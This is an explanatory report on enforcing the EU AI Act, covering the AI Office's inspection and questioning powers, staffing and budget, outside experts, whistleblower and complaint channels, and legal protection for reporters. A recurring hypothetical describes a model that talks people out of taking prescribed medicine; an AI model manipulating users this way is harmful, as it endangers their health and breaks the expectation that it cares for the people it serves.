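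However, officials' questions must relate to the inspection, and the inspection must concern a rule for AI systems. Some of those rules can justify questions about the underlying model. For example, a system can fall under the new ban on generating non-consensual intimate images because it lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and developers often apply both while training the model. An inspector checking an image generator could therefore properly ask how the company cleaned its training data. But none of the rules for systems now in force requires a company to assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, so the same inspector would have no good reason to ask about that.

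Under Recital 33, the Office also "may not circumvent" specific conditions on one of its powers by relying on a related general power. For example, Article 75a(4) limits entry to premises in the EU, so the Office can't enter premises elsewhere by relying on the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which refers to "any premises" that a company uses for its business.

The recital covers powers over systems and doesn't mention investigations of models, so it doesn't directly forbid the Office from using a chatbot inspection to learn about a model. A company would still cite it to argue that legislators who were so careful about limits can't have intended chatbot inspections to make up for missing powers over models. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

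Two competition cases suggest how the Court of Justice might approach the question. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), it held that the Commission could not use what it found in an inspection for purposes other than the stated one, but could open a new inquiry to check information it had come across by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a complaint that their inspection did not cover. They found documents about it, and the Commission ordered further inspections. The Court annulled the decisions ordering those further inspections.

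If the Court applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, a chatbot inspection that served as a pretext for investigating the model would probably be unlawful. But if an answer about the model came up in a genuine inspection, Article 75a(8) may allow the Office to use it directly as evidence, though it would be safer to treat it as a lead and obtain the same fact through a formal request under Article 91.

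### Asking without a right to question

The Office can still invite a model provider's employees to talk, and nothing prevents it from asking to meet a particular engineer in a structured dialogue. If the company sends someone else, officials at least learn that it would prefer they not meet that engineer.

The Commission should record its conversations with company staff. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must record any interview, formal or informal, in which it gathers information about a competition case. The AI Act has no rules on interviews in investigations of AI models, but a provider facing a fine would very likely invoke the same principle if the Commission relied on an unrecorded conversation.

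The European Commission can compel answers about a model only by sending written questions under Article 91. The maximum fine for a misleading reply, as a percentage of turnover, is three times that for misleading an inspector about a chatbot. However, the Commission can't choose who answers, and its officials can't ask follow-up questions on the spot. They have to send another letter and set another deadline.

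The Office can reduce this disadvantage by asking narrow questions. A company can answer "Describe your process for assessing biological risks" with a polished essay, but it would find it harder to be vague about who attended the meeting on the model's release and which test results they had seen. The Office could also ask which employees the company consulted before it replied. If the company's lawyer had avoided an engineer with inconvenient knowledge, the lawyer would then have to leave that engineer off the list or go and speak to them.

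### Competition law and the Digital Services Act

The Commission has much broader interview powers in competition law and under the Digital Services Act. Article 19 of Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on competition investigations, allows it to interview any person who consents, and Article 20 allows its inspectors to ask a company's staff for explanations on the spot. Similarly, Article 68 of the Digital Services Act covers voluntary interviews, and Article 69 covers questions during inspections.

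| | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act: systems | AI Act: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express power to interview people who consent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Right to question staff during an inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daily penalties | To make a company submit to an inspection | To make a company submit to an inspection | To make it submit and to obtain answers | No |

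For AI systems, the Act is slightly stronger than the older laws in one respect, because it explicitly allows daily penalties to enforce correct and complete answers. It is weaker outside inspections. In a competition case, the Commission can interview any former employee, customer or rival who agrees, but the AI Act has no equivalent clause, even for AI systems. Former employees are especially important because those who left an AI company over its safety practices may be the most willing to talk about them.

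The Office can presumably still listen to anyone who approaches it. But an express power would set out how officials record a statement and what a witness can expect, and it would make the result harder for the company to challenge.

The difference between systems and models is harder to justify. The law firm Orrick (2024) described model providers as an exception to the market surveillance regime when the original Act was nearing adoption. That regime developed for products, which an inspector can take off a shelf and test. Models got separate rules based on documents and technical evaluations, and legislators didn't revisit them in 2026, when they gave the Office the right to question staff about systems.

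### The privilege against self-incrimination

A company doesn't have to answer every question the Office has the right to ask. The leading case is *Orkem* (1989), about a French chemicals company that the Commission suspected of taking part in a cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must answer questions of fact and hand over existing documents, even if the answers or documents help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself.

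It can be hard to tell which questions a company must answer. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* (2001), the EU's lower court struck out questions that would have required a steel company to describe the purpose of its meetings with competitors. An AI company would probably have to tell inspectors when it ran a test, what the test measured and who received the results. It could refuse to say whether it had knowingly released an unlawful chatbot. A question about why managers had ignored the results would fall somewhere in between, though it is often the most important one for proving intent or negligence. If the reasons are in an email or the minutes of a meeting, the company must normally hand these over, because the privilege against self-incrimination doesn't protect documents that already exist.

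These cases come from competition law, but the same approach should apply to the AI Act. Recital 33 requires the Office to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, from which the courts now derive the right to silence. Correspondence with independent outside lawyers would probably also be protected from inspectors, as it is in competition cases. EU competition law does not protect advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

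Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), which concerned an insider-trading investigation in Italy, the Court of Justice held that a person may refuse to give answers that could expose them to punitive sanctions. An engineer at an AI company would rarely face that risk, because the Office fines companies. The engineer might still have reason to stay silent if the answer suggested that they had personally committed an offence under national law.

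### Two engineers who know the same fact

Suppose an AI company based in San Francisco has a subsidiary in Dublin. The company tests a new model and finds that it talks some people out of taking prescribed medicine. Managers shelve the test report and put the model into the company's chatbot. A safety engineer in Dublin and a colleague in San Francisco have both read the report.

The Office suspects that the chatbot breaks the ban on harmful manipulation, a rule for AI systems. It informs the Irish authority, obtains a judge's authorisation if Irish law requires it, and enters the Dublin office. Officials ask the engineer whether the test took place, what it found and who received the report, and they record the answers. The company risks daily penalties if it tells the engineer to keep quiet.

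The company may first dispute whether the Office can enter. Article 75a(4) covers premises of "the operator concerned", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* reproduces the Act's definition of an operator, which includes providers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. If the Dublin subsidiary is the chatbot's provider or authorised representative, the company has little basis for objecting. If the subsidiary only employs researchers for the American parent, the company could claim that the premises don't belong to an operator. A court might well treat the parent and subsidiary as one business, as EU competition law often does, but the text doesn't settle this.

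Officials can't enter the San Francisco office, but they may be able to question the colleague there. The words "located in the Union" appear only in the clause on entering premises, while the clause on explanations refers to "staff" without mentioning where they work. The Office could ask the company to put the colleague on a video call as part of a remote inspection, and threaten penalties if it refused.

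The company would object that EU officials were exercising their powers on American soil. An interim ruling from 2024 gives the Office some support. Inspectors acting under a law on foreign subsidies had visited the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the Commission's demand, and the court's president refused. That ruling concerned emails, however, and no EU court has decided whether the Commission can compel testimony from an employee in another country. If it can't, companies have a reason to keep their most knowledgeable safety staff outside the EU.

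Now suppose the Office is investigating the model. Harmful manipulation is also one of the systemic risks the provider must assess, so the shelved report is just as relevant. It may show that the company knew about the danger. But the Office can't compel either engineer to answer questions. It can send the company a written request, but the lawyers in San Francisco will draft the reply. It can propose a structured dialogue and ask for both engineers to attend, but the company can send its head of policy instead.

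The chatbot gives the Office another way to investigate here only because manipulation falls under both the rules for models and the rules for systems. If the shelved report had been about biological weapons, the Office could not have based an inspection on the rules for systems. It would have had to request the report in writing or hope that one of the engineers came forward.

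## The AI Office's staff, budget and outside experts

When its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the AI Office had about 145 staff, half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. A Commission official told Soares in late July that the AI safety unit had 38 people and the regulation and compliance unit 34. The safety unit deals with risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the compliance unit deals with the Act's rules more generally.

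The other units mostly promote AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four of them, covering robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life sciences. An official who helps hospitals adopt AI counts towards the 145 but is unlikely to test a model for biological risks.

Even 72 probably overstates the number of investigators. The Office also writes guidelines and templates, and the AI Omnibus made it responsible for supervising chatbots and other systems as well as models. Much of that work presumably falls to the compliance unit.

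### Why the published figures differ

Most of the published staff figures are compatible when read with their dates. In May 2024 the Commission announced an office of more than 140 people, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who has long pressed for a larger office, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, only about 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). The office took about two years to reach the announced size.

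By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but it had only 145 in July 2026. The Commission's website still listed "more than 125" in May 2026, which was probably out of date.

The figures for the safety unit are harder to reconcile. Virkkunen gave one figure in a reply to an MEP, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web published a lower figure in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and Uuk (2026) cited a count from the New York Times in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

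| Date in 2026 | People in the AI safety unit | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June | More than 40 | Virkkunen's reply to the MEP |
| 28 July | 36 | The Next Web |
| 30 July | 38 | Commission official, quoted by Soares |
| 27 September | About 40 | New York Times |

These differences could be due to staff turnover, trainees, or recruits who had not yet started. The figure of 38 is the most useful because the same official also gave figures for the compliance unit and the whole Office. It also fits Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which gives a combined total of 71 for the two units, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures.

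Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the nonprofit SaferAI, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". Each unit alone is close to that size, so Touzet may have counted only one of them.

### The posts planned for 2027

The Commission has proposed 38 additional staff for the AI Office in the EU's 2027 budget. Soares noted that this expansion still depended on the budget procedure, although Fortune (2026) described it as already under way. Politis reported that the Commission has also advertised contract positions in the two enforcement units and expects about 40 to become available during 2027. Nair, on the website Forkast, listed the roles as technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

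The 38 staff and the 40 contract positions are probably the same expansion, because the numbers are close and the year and purpose match, though neither Soares nor Politis connects them. If they are the same and all go to the two units, those units will grow from 72 people to about 110. If they are separate, the units could reach 150. Nair's total of about 165 for the whole Office after the recruitment seems to add 40 to the old figure of 125. Adding 40 to 145 instead would give about 185.

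An earlier plan was larger. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision. The Commission may have planned to find the other 15 by moving existing staff, or it may have reduced its request.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, set out its position on the budget in September in *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). The European Parliament must also agree to the budget, and neither institution is known to have announced a decision on the AI Office's posts. If they don't adopt a budget by January, the EU has to spend month by month based on the previous year's budget, which could delay new posts.

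If each person cost €100,000 a year, 38 people would cost €3.8 million, or about 0.002% of the €193 billion in commitments that the Commission proposed for the 2027 EU budget. Politics is probably the harder problem, since member states have long pressed the Commission to limit its headcount.

### Why hiring is hard

The Office competes for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. In 2025 it advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay low taxes. Transformer described this as decent pay for an academic, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The EU's rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly wants.

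Recruitment also takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The application deadline for the Lead Scientific Adviser passed in December 2024, but that post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still empty in autumn 2025. If recruitment for the 2027 posts is as slow, the new staff will contribute little to the Office's first year of enforcement.

Staff must also be EU citizens. This normally excludes British researchers, although London is one of Europe's main centres of AI research. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that an implicit political desire for a mix of nationalities narrows the choice further. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface says many European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer to work in cities such as Paris or Amsterdam.

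The Office has still recruited some well-qualified people. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Later recruits include Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Simon Möller, who came from Google. Virkkunen told the MEP that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But at least two staff members moved from the Office to the UK institute in 2025.

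Contract positions may make it harder to keep staff. Contract agents in the Commission's own departments can normally stay for at most six years, but the Commission may have up to ten years to fine a model provider, and a court case can follow. An engineer who tested a model could therefore leave before a court examines the test.

### What the AI Omnibus says about resources

The AI Omnibus addresses the shortage in several places, including a new provision on the Office's resources in Article 64(3) of the AI Act and a recital on permanent staff (Recital 29 of the Omnibus). Supporters of a larger office can cite both in budget debates, but neither creates any posts, because the European Parliament and the Council decide on those each year in the budget.

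The Omnibus also provides for recovering costs from operators in breach. EU product safety law similarly lets member states allow their authorities to reclaim the cost of testing products that turn out to break the rules. Cost recovery could make an expensive investigation easier to justify, but the Office has to pay first and gets nothing back if it finds no breach. Articles 91 to 93, which contain the main investigative powers over models, have no equivalent provision.

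Supervision under the Digital Services Act has a more dependable source of money. Very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to fund their own supervision, whether or not they have broken the law. Model providers pay no such fee under the AI Act, so the staff who supervise them depend on the general EU budget.

### Outside experts

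#### The scientific panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser

According to the European Commission, the scientific panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risks, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The panel advises the Office on which models pose systemic risks and helps it develop ways to test them. It can also send formal alerts about dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model. The panel cannot open a case or fine anyone.

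The panel has sixty experts, nearly as many people as the two enforcement units, but they are advisers who also support the national authorities, and most presumably have full-time jobs elsewhere. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, which excludes anyone who currently works for one.

The Office's most senior scientist is its Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. He supports the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including how it tests and evaluates them. His job also covers innovation and adoption, so he doesn't work only on enforcement.

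#### Contractors

In spring 2025 the Office planned a tender worth €9.08 million for outside help with assessing models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It had six parts, or lots:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI;
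- software and infrastructure for running tests on AI agents.

For each of the five risk areas, the contractor would hold workshops on how the harm could occur, build evaluation tools and monitor the risk over time. It would also write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. Much of this work is preparation, and the contract doesn't entitle the contractor to demand access to anyone's model. For a formal evaluation, the Commission must appoint the evaluators and check their independence.

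The lots average about €1.5 million each, which is less than some researchers at leading AI companies earn in a year. The money could still pay for many evaluations if the Office can reuse the tools, for example by running the same cyber test on every new model. But it would have to keep updating the test, because models improve quickly and an old test may no longer show what they can do.

#### Other EU bodies

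The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), whose specialists help enforce the Digital Services Act by examining the algorithms of large platforms. Because ECAT is part of the Commission, its staff could help the AI Office analyse data or design tests without the Office having to run a tender. But they have no separate power to investigate model providers, and their experience with recommendation algorithms is only partly relevant to testing a model for biological risks.

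ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs. Pisonero Hernández reported that the US developer Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to The Next Web, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some leading models, including Mythos, in the months before August 2026. They had to rely on the companies' goodwill then, but the Office can now compel access.

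National authorities are unlikely to have many experts to spare. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical staff to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Comparison with other regulators and the companies

The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act is the closest comparison. Christoph described it as larger than the AI Office's and said it could draw on years of experience in competition law. The team opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. X received its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. The AI Office has fewer people and less experience, so it is unlikely to move much faster.

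The two teams could share some of the work. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. Uuk reported that Lena-Maria Böswald of interface recommended that the teams connect their risk assessments. The teams would still need the company's consent before using evidence gathered under one law to enforce the other.

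The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cited. It can also pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles.

The institute studies and tests models but cannot fine their developers, so it can spend most of its time on research. The AI Office also has to prepare cases that will stand up in court. Still, the comparison suggests that a European government can hire many technical staff if it relaxes its usual rules on pay and nationality.

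The Office is harder to compare with the companies it supervises, because the AI Act doesn't require them to publish the size of their safety teams. The companies also have an advantage besides staff numbers, because their researchers can follow a model throughout its training, while an official who starts with a written request has to work out from documents what the researchers did.

### How many people the Office needs

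Critics have proposed much larger numbers. Voss wanted more than 200 people working on the AI rules in 2025. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain concluded that the projected staffing and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph did not report how Pour Demain calculated that figure. Pour Demain also campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its figure is best read as an informed advocate's estimate.

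Even if all the posts planned for 2027 go to the two enforcement units, the units will still be about 50 people short of that target. The real gap is probably larger, because Pour Demain's figure covers only the supervision of models, and the compliance unit also works on AI systems.

On 18 May 2026, five MEPs from several political groups, including Voss, wrote to the Commission about the Office's resources, warning that its growth did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". In June, Virkkunen was replying to a different MEP, Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She gave the staff numbers and pointed out that companies would soon have to answer requests for information and give access to their models. The Commission said the 38 additional staff it proposed would help it "efficiently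 exercise the new enforcement tasks", which implies that it also considers the present number too low.

Legal powers can make up for some of the shortage, because a company that must answer a question does part of the work itself, but someone still has to check the answer. In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on computing power and test results, as Uuk reported.

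Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus its limited resources on the few providers that develop the most capable models, and shouldn't wait for a major incident. Touzet suggested that the Office could start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

If the safety unit divided its 38 people equally among the more than 20 organisations that have signed the Code of Practice, each would get fewer than two. Dividing them among five leading providers instead would give each seven or eight, enough for a small team that knows the company's models well.

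Concentrating on a few providers also has drawbacks. Smaller companies could conclude that nobody will check them, and the most capable models don't always come from the same companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above leading American models on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web. The Office could still check smaller companies by leaving simple checks that need little technical expertise, such as whether a provider has published its training summary, to the compliance unit.

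SaferAI's advice also conflicts with the Commission's promise of "increased trust" for companies that sign the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, so a strategy based on capability would send the safety unit's specialists mainly to companies that expect less scrutiny.

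## The Whistleblower Tool: who can report and what happens to a report

The AI Office opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, an online reporting channel, on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). That was more than eight months before the Office could investigate or fine a model provider. An engineer who has read a shelved test report, for example, can use the tool to tell the Office about it without waiting for officials to ask. A good report can save the Office's few investigators months by identifying a document they would never have known to request.

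The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, describes the tool in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) as the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it isn't neutral, and it acknowledges that it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

### Who can report, and about what

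The tool is for people "professionally connected" to a provider. *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025) quotes the Commission's questions and answers, which list current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers, and reads the rule as covering anyone who learned the information they report through work. A consultant who reviewed how a provider stores its model weights could therefore send a report, and so could a safety researcher who resigned last year. Reports from former employees are useful because the Office has no express power to interview them.

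Whistleblowers don't have to live in the EU. *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, points out that AI workers in the United States can use the tool, although the Office can't protect them from retaliation.

A report can concern a general-purpose model or an AI system that the Office supervises. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, lists possible breaches of the Act's bans, transparency rules, rules for high-risk systems and duties for model providers. The Office also welcomes information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer therefore doesn't need to work out which article the company broke, or to have definite proof. But the Office can enforce only the AI Act, so a report about something dangerous that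 the Act allows may not lead to any action.

The tool accepts reports about both models and systems, so an engineer can volunteer an account of a model's safety tests even though officials have no power to compel one.

The European Commission accepts reports in any official EU language, with supporting documents. The documents can be in any relevant format, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). A sender could presumably attach a spreadsheet of test results or a screenshot of a chat between colleagues.

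EQS Group, a German software company, very probably hosts the Whistleblower Tool. Its copyright notice appears at the foot of the Office's separate Complaint Tool, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, and Latvijas Banka gives web addresses for both tools on the same domain.

### From submission to feedback

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer in San Francisco reports a shelved test for biological risks. The engineer describes what happened, attaches any documents and decides whether to give a name. The tool provides a secure inbox where the engineer can later read and reply to messages from the Office.

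The European Commission has a similar tool for competition cases, which it explains in *Whistleblowers and Informants*. An outside company gives the sender a passcode and delivers the message without the sender's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The AI Act tool probably works in much the same way. If an anonymous sender loses the passcode or never logs in again, officials have no other way to reach them.

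Three dedicated staff members receive all reports, according to AIWI, and the Office needs the sender's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The small number reduces the risk of a leak, but three people are unlikely to have the expertise to judge every report. They will presumably have to consult colleagues in the AI safety unit about a report on a biological test, for example.

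According to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office has agreed to confirm receipt within seven working days, which would be 10 March in this example. It has also agreed to tell the engineer within 14 working days, by 19 March, whether it is competent to handle the case.

A test of a general-purpose model is clearly within the Office's competence, but a hiring tool that a small company built on someone else's model would usually be a matter for a national authority. AIWI expects the Office to refer such cases to national channels, while Blueprint for Free Speech expects it to advise senders where to go. If senders are only advised, an anonymous sender may have to start again with an authority that doesn't accept anonymous reports. The Whistleblower Directive, the EU law that protects people who report breaches, lets each member state decide whether its authorities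 must accept them.

If the Office has authority over the matter, officials can send questions through the inbox. They might ask which version of the model the team tested, who received the results and what the company called the report. The engineer can answer without giving a name. This may be the closest officials get to interviewing a model provider's employee without the company's lawyers present. However, the engineer can stop replying at any time, and written answers may take days to arrive.

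The Office gives the engineer feedback within three months, so by early June, or within six months in exceptional circumstances. The Directive defines feedback as information about the action an authority has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for it. The engineer might learn that the Office intends to look into the matter, or that it is closing the file. The deadline applies only to the feedback, and an investigation could last for years.

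The engineer will probably never learn what the company told the Office or what the Office's own tests found, because the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential business information. The Office is also unlikely to reveal whether a colleague had reported the same thing. Whistleblowers have no right to a copy of any preliminary findings. They also have no right to comment before the Commission closes the case, although downstream providers that have complained do. The engineer may therefore have little chance to object if officials have misunderstood the test.

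### What anonymity protects

In *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement*, Hinck and van den Boom (2025) studied the Commission's whistleblower tool for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law on the market power of the largest digital platforms. An informant is fully anonymous if nobody, including the authority, knows who they are, and partially anonymous if the authority knows but keeps the name from outsiders. Hinck and van den Boom note that the Commission's whistleblower tools allow both.

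Full anonymity protects the sender better because officials can't leak a name they don't have, but it also makes the report harder to check. The Commission tells informants in competition cases that it is more likely to act if they give their name and position and explain how they got their information. An engineer who gives the Office their name has to trust it to keep that name secret for as long as the case lasts, even as its staff changes.

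Neither kind of anonymity hides the content of the report. Hinck and van den Boom point out that the Commission can't verify a claim without enough detail and won't investigate it, but details that only a few people know can reveal who sent them. Suppose six people saw the biological test results, and the engineer was the only one who objected when a manager shelved them. When the Office asks the company for those results, the manager will have a good idea who reported them.

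The company may also have records that identify the engineer. Its servers may log who opened or copied the report, and the file itself may contain a name or a hidden mark. Encryption protects a document on its way to the Office, but it doesn't remove these traces, and using a work laptop would add more.

The consent rule may not help much here. It clearly covers the engineer's name, but officials have to judge for themselves whether a fact known to only six people also counts as identifying information.

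Officials can reduce the risk by asking for every biological test from the past year, so that the shelved report is one document among many. But a broad request makes it easier for the company to answer vaguely, so officials may have to choose between protecting the engineer and getting a precise answer. The engineer can help by telling them through the inbox how many people knew about the test and which documents circulated more widely. If the company identifies the engineer anyway, the tool can't help further, and the engineer has only the legal protection against retaliation.

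### Complaints from the public and from downstream companies

The Office has two other channels, and both require complainants to identify themselves. The Complaint Tool is open to any person or organisation with grounds to believe that an AI system breaks the Act. They don't need a professional connection to the company, but the Office must be responsible for supervising the system. The systems it supervises include chatbots such as ChatGPT and, as PPC Land pointed out, AI systems inside platforms such as Instagram, YouTube and LinkedIn.

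Complainants must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail. They receive a reference number, and the European Commission tells them if the complaint is outside the Office's remit. If the complainant consents, the Commission may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights.

PPC Land points out that the tool's description of its scope omits some exceptions in the Act, including those for certain systems that financial institutions and law enforcement bodies provide. Someone who follows the instructions carefully could therefore still complain to the wrong authority.

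Downstream providers can complain about the duties of model providers through a separate channel, which opened on 31 July 2026. The Complaint Tool does not accept these complaints. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company must email a signed form, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A travel company could use this channel if OpenAI didn't give it the information it needed about GPT-5.

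Such a complaint is commercially risky because the travel company would be accusing a supplier that its own product depends on. PPC Land reported from the channel's privacy statement that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file, and that the company under investigation can gain access to the file to defend itself. Hinck and van den Boom cite Apple's ban of the games company Epic from its App Store, which observers saw as retaliation for Epic's lawsuits and its cooperation with the authorities. They also warn that a platform can retaliate in ways that are much harder to prove, such as changing its rankings. A model provider could perhaps do something similar by delaying a customer's access to new models.

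It is less clear whether one of the travel company's engineers could report OpenAI anonymously through the Whistleblower Tool. AIWI's reading should allow this, because the engineer learned about the problem through work. Hinck and van den Boom similarly conclude that the Whistleblower Directive covers the typical business user of a large platform, such as an app developer. But the Commission's list of people with a professional connection doesn't mention customers, so the Office might disagree.

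| Who | What they want to report | Where to report it | Name required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former engineer at a model developer | A shelved safety test | Whistleblower Tool | No |
| Chatbot user or consumer organisation | A chatbot such as ChatGPT that doesn't disclose that it is a machine | Complaint Tool | Yes |
| Company that builds on another developer's model | Missing information about the model | Channel for downstream providers | Yes |
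| Job applicant | A hiring tool built on another company's model | National authority | Depends on the country |
| Novelist with no link to the developer | A model whose developer ignored her copyright opt-out | None of the Office's three channels | – |

Authors and publishers, such as the novelist, often have the strongest reason to complain about a breach of the copyright duty, but they don't qualify for any of the three channels unless they also build products on the model or have a professional connection to its developer. The same is true of an independent researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous answers. They can all still write to the Office, which can investigate on its own initiative, but they can't lodge a formal complaint with it about the model.

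### How many reports the Office receives

The Commission does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received through the Whistleblower Tool. Its figures for similar tools are patchy:

- The competition tool, which opened in 2017, received about 100 messages a year, according to the European Commission (2023).
- The DMA tool received 20 submissions in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). It opened on 30 April that year, so this is equivalent to about 30 a year. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives no figure for 2025.
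- The European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space*, which describes the tool for the Digital Services Act, gives no figure.

The DMA tool is probably the better guide, because the competition tool covers companies across the whole economy. The DMA applied to only seven companies at the end of 2024, though thousands of businesses that depend on them could also send information. If the AI Act tool received reports at the same rate, its three staff would get two or three a month. They could read that many carefully, but a single complicated report might occupy the safety unit's specialists for weeks.

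A low number of reports would be hard to interpret. AIWI expects a strong official channel to push companies to improve their internal ones, in which case some engineers may get a problem fixed without contacting the Office. Others may not know about the tool or trust it. The Commission could make the number more informative by also publishing how many reports were within its competence and how many led to a request for information. Yearly totals across all companies would be unlikely to expose anyone.

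## Legal protection for people who report

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has banned companies from dismissing or otherwise punishing people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects a safety engineer in Dublin who tells the AI Office about a shelved test, but probably not a colleague in San Francisco who sends the same report.

### How the AI Act brings in the Directive

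Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). The article does not distinguish between models and systems, so it covers reports about both.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) mainly covers laws listed in its annex, under headings such as product safety and data protection. Legislators amended the Directive when they adopted the Digital Markets Act, but for the AI Act they relied on Article 87 of that Act instead.

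That choice could matter in court, because a directive requires governments to pass laws and doesn't normally bind private employers by itself. If an engineer loses their job in a country whose whistleblower law doesn't mention the AI Act, they will have to argue that Article 87 fills the gap because it is part of a regulation, which applies directly. The argument seems strong, since the article would otherwise have little effect, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

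When the Whistleblower Tool opened, Article 87 had not yet taken effect. In a statement quoted by Creatives Unite, the Commission warned at the time that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach had "no legal protection against retaliation". Pingen noted that they had to rely mainly on the Office's promise of confidentiality.

Other EU laws covered some reports even then. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* lists product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security. An engineer could therefore claim protection for reporting that a chatbot was leaking users' conversations, but probably not for reporting a missing assessment of biological risks.

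AIWI argued that the gap was smaller than this because the AI Act is itself a product safety law, but the Directive's product safety heading covers only the laws in the annex. A better argument might have been that the Directive also covers breaches "relating to the internal market", since Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives improving the internal market as one of its purposes. The Commission evidently took a narrower view.

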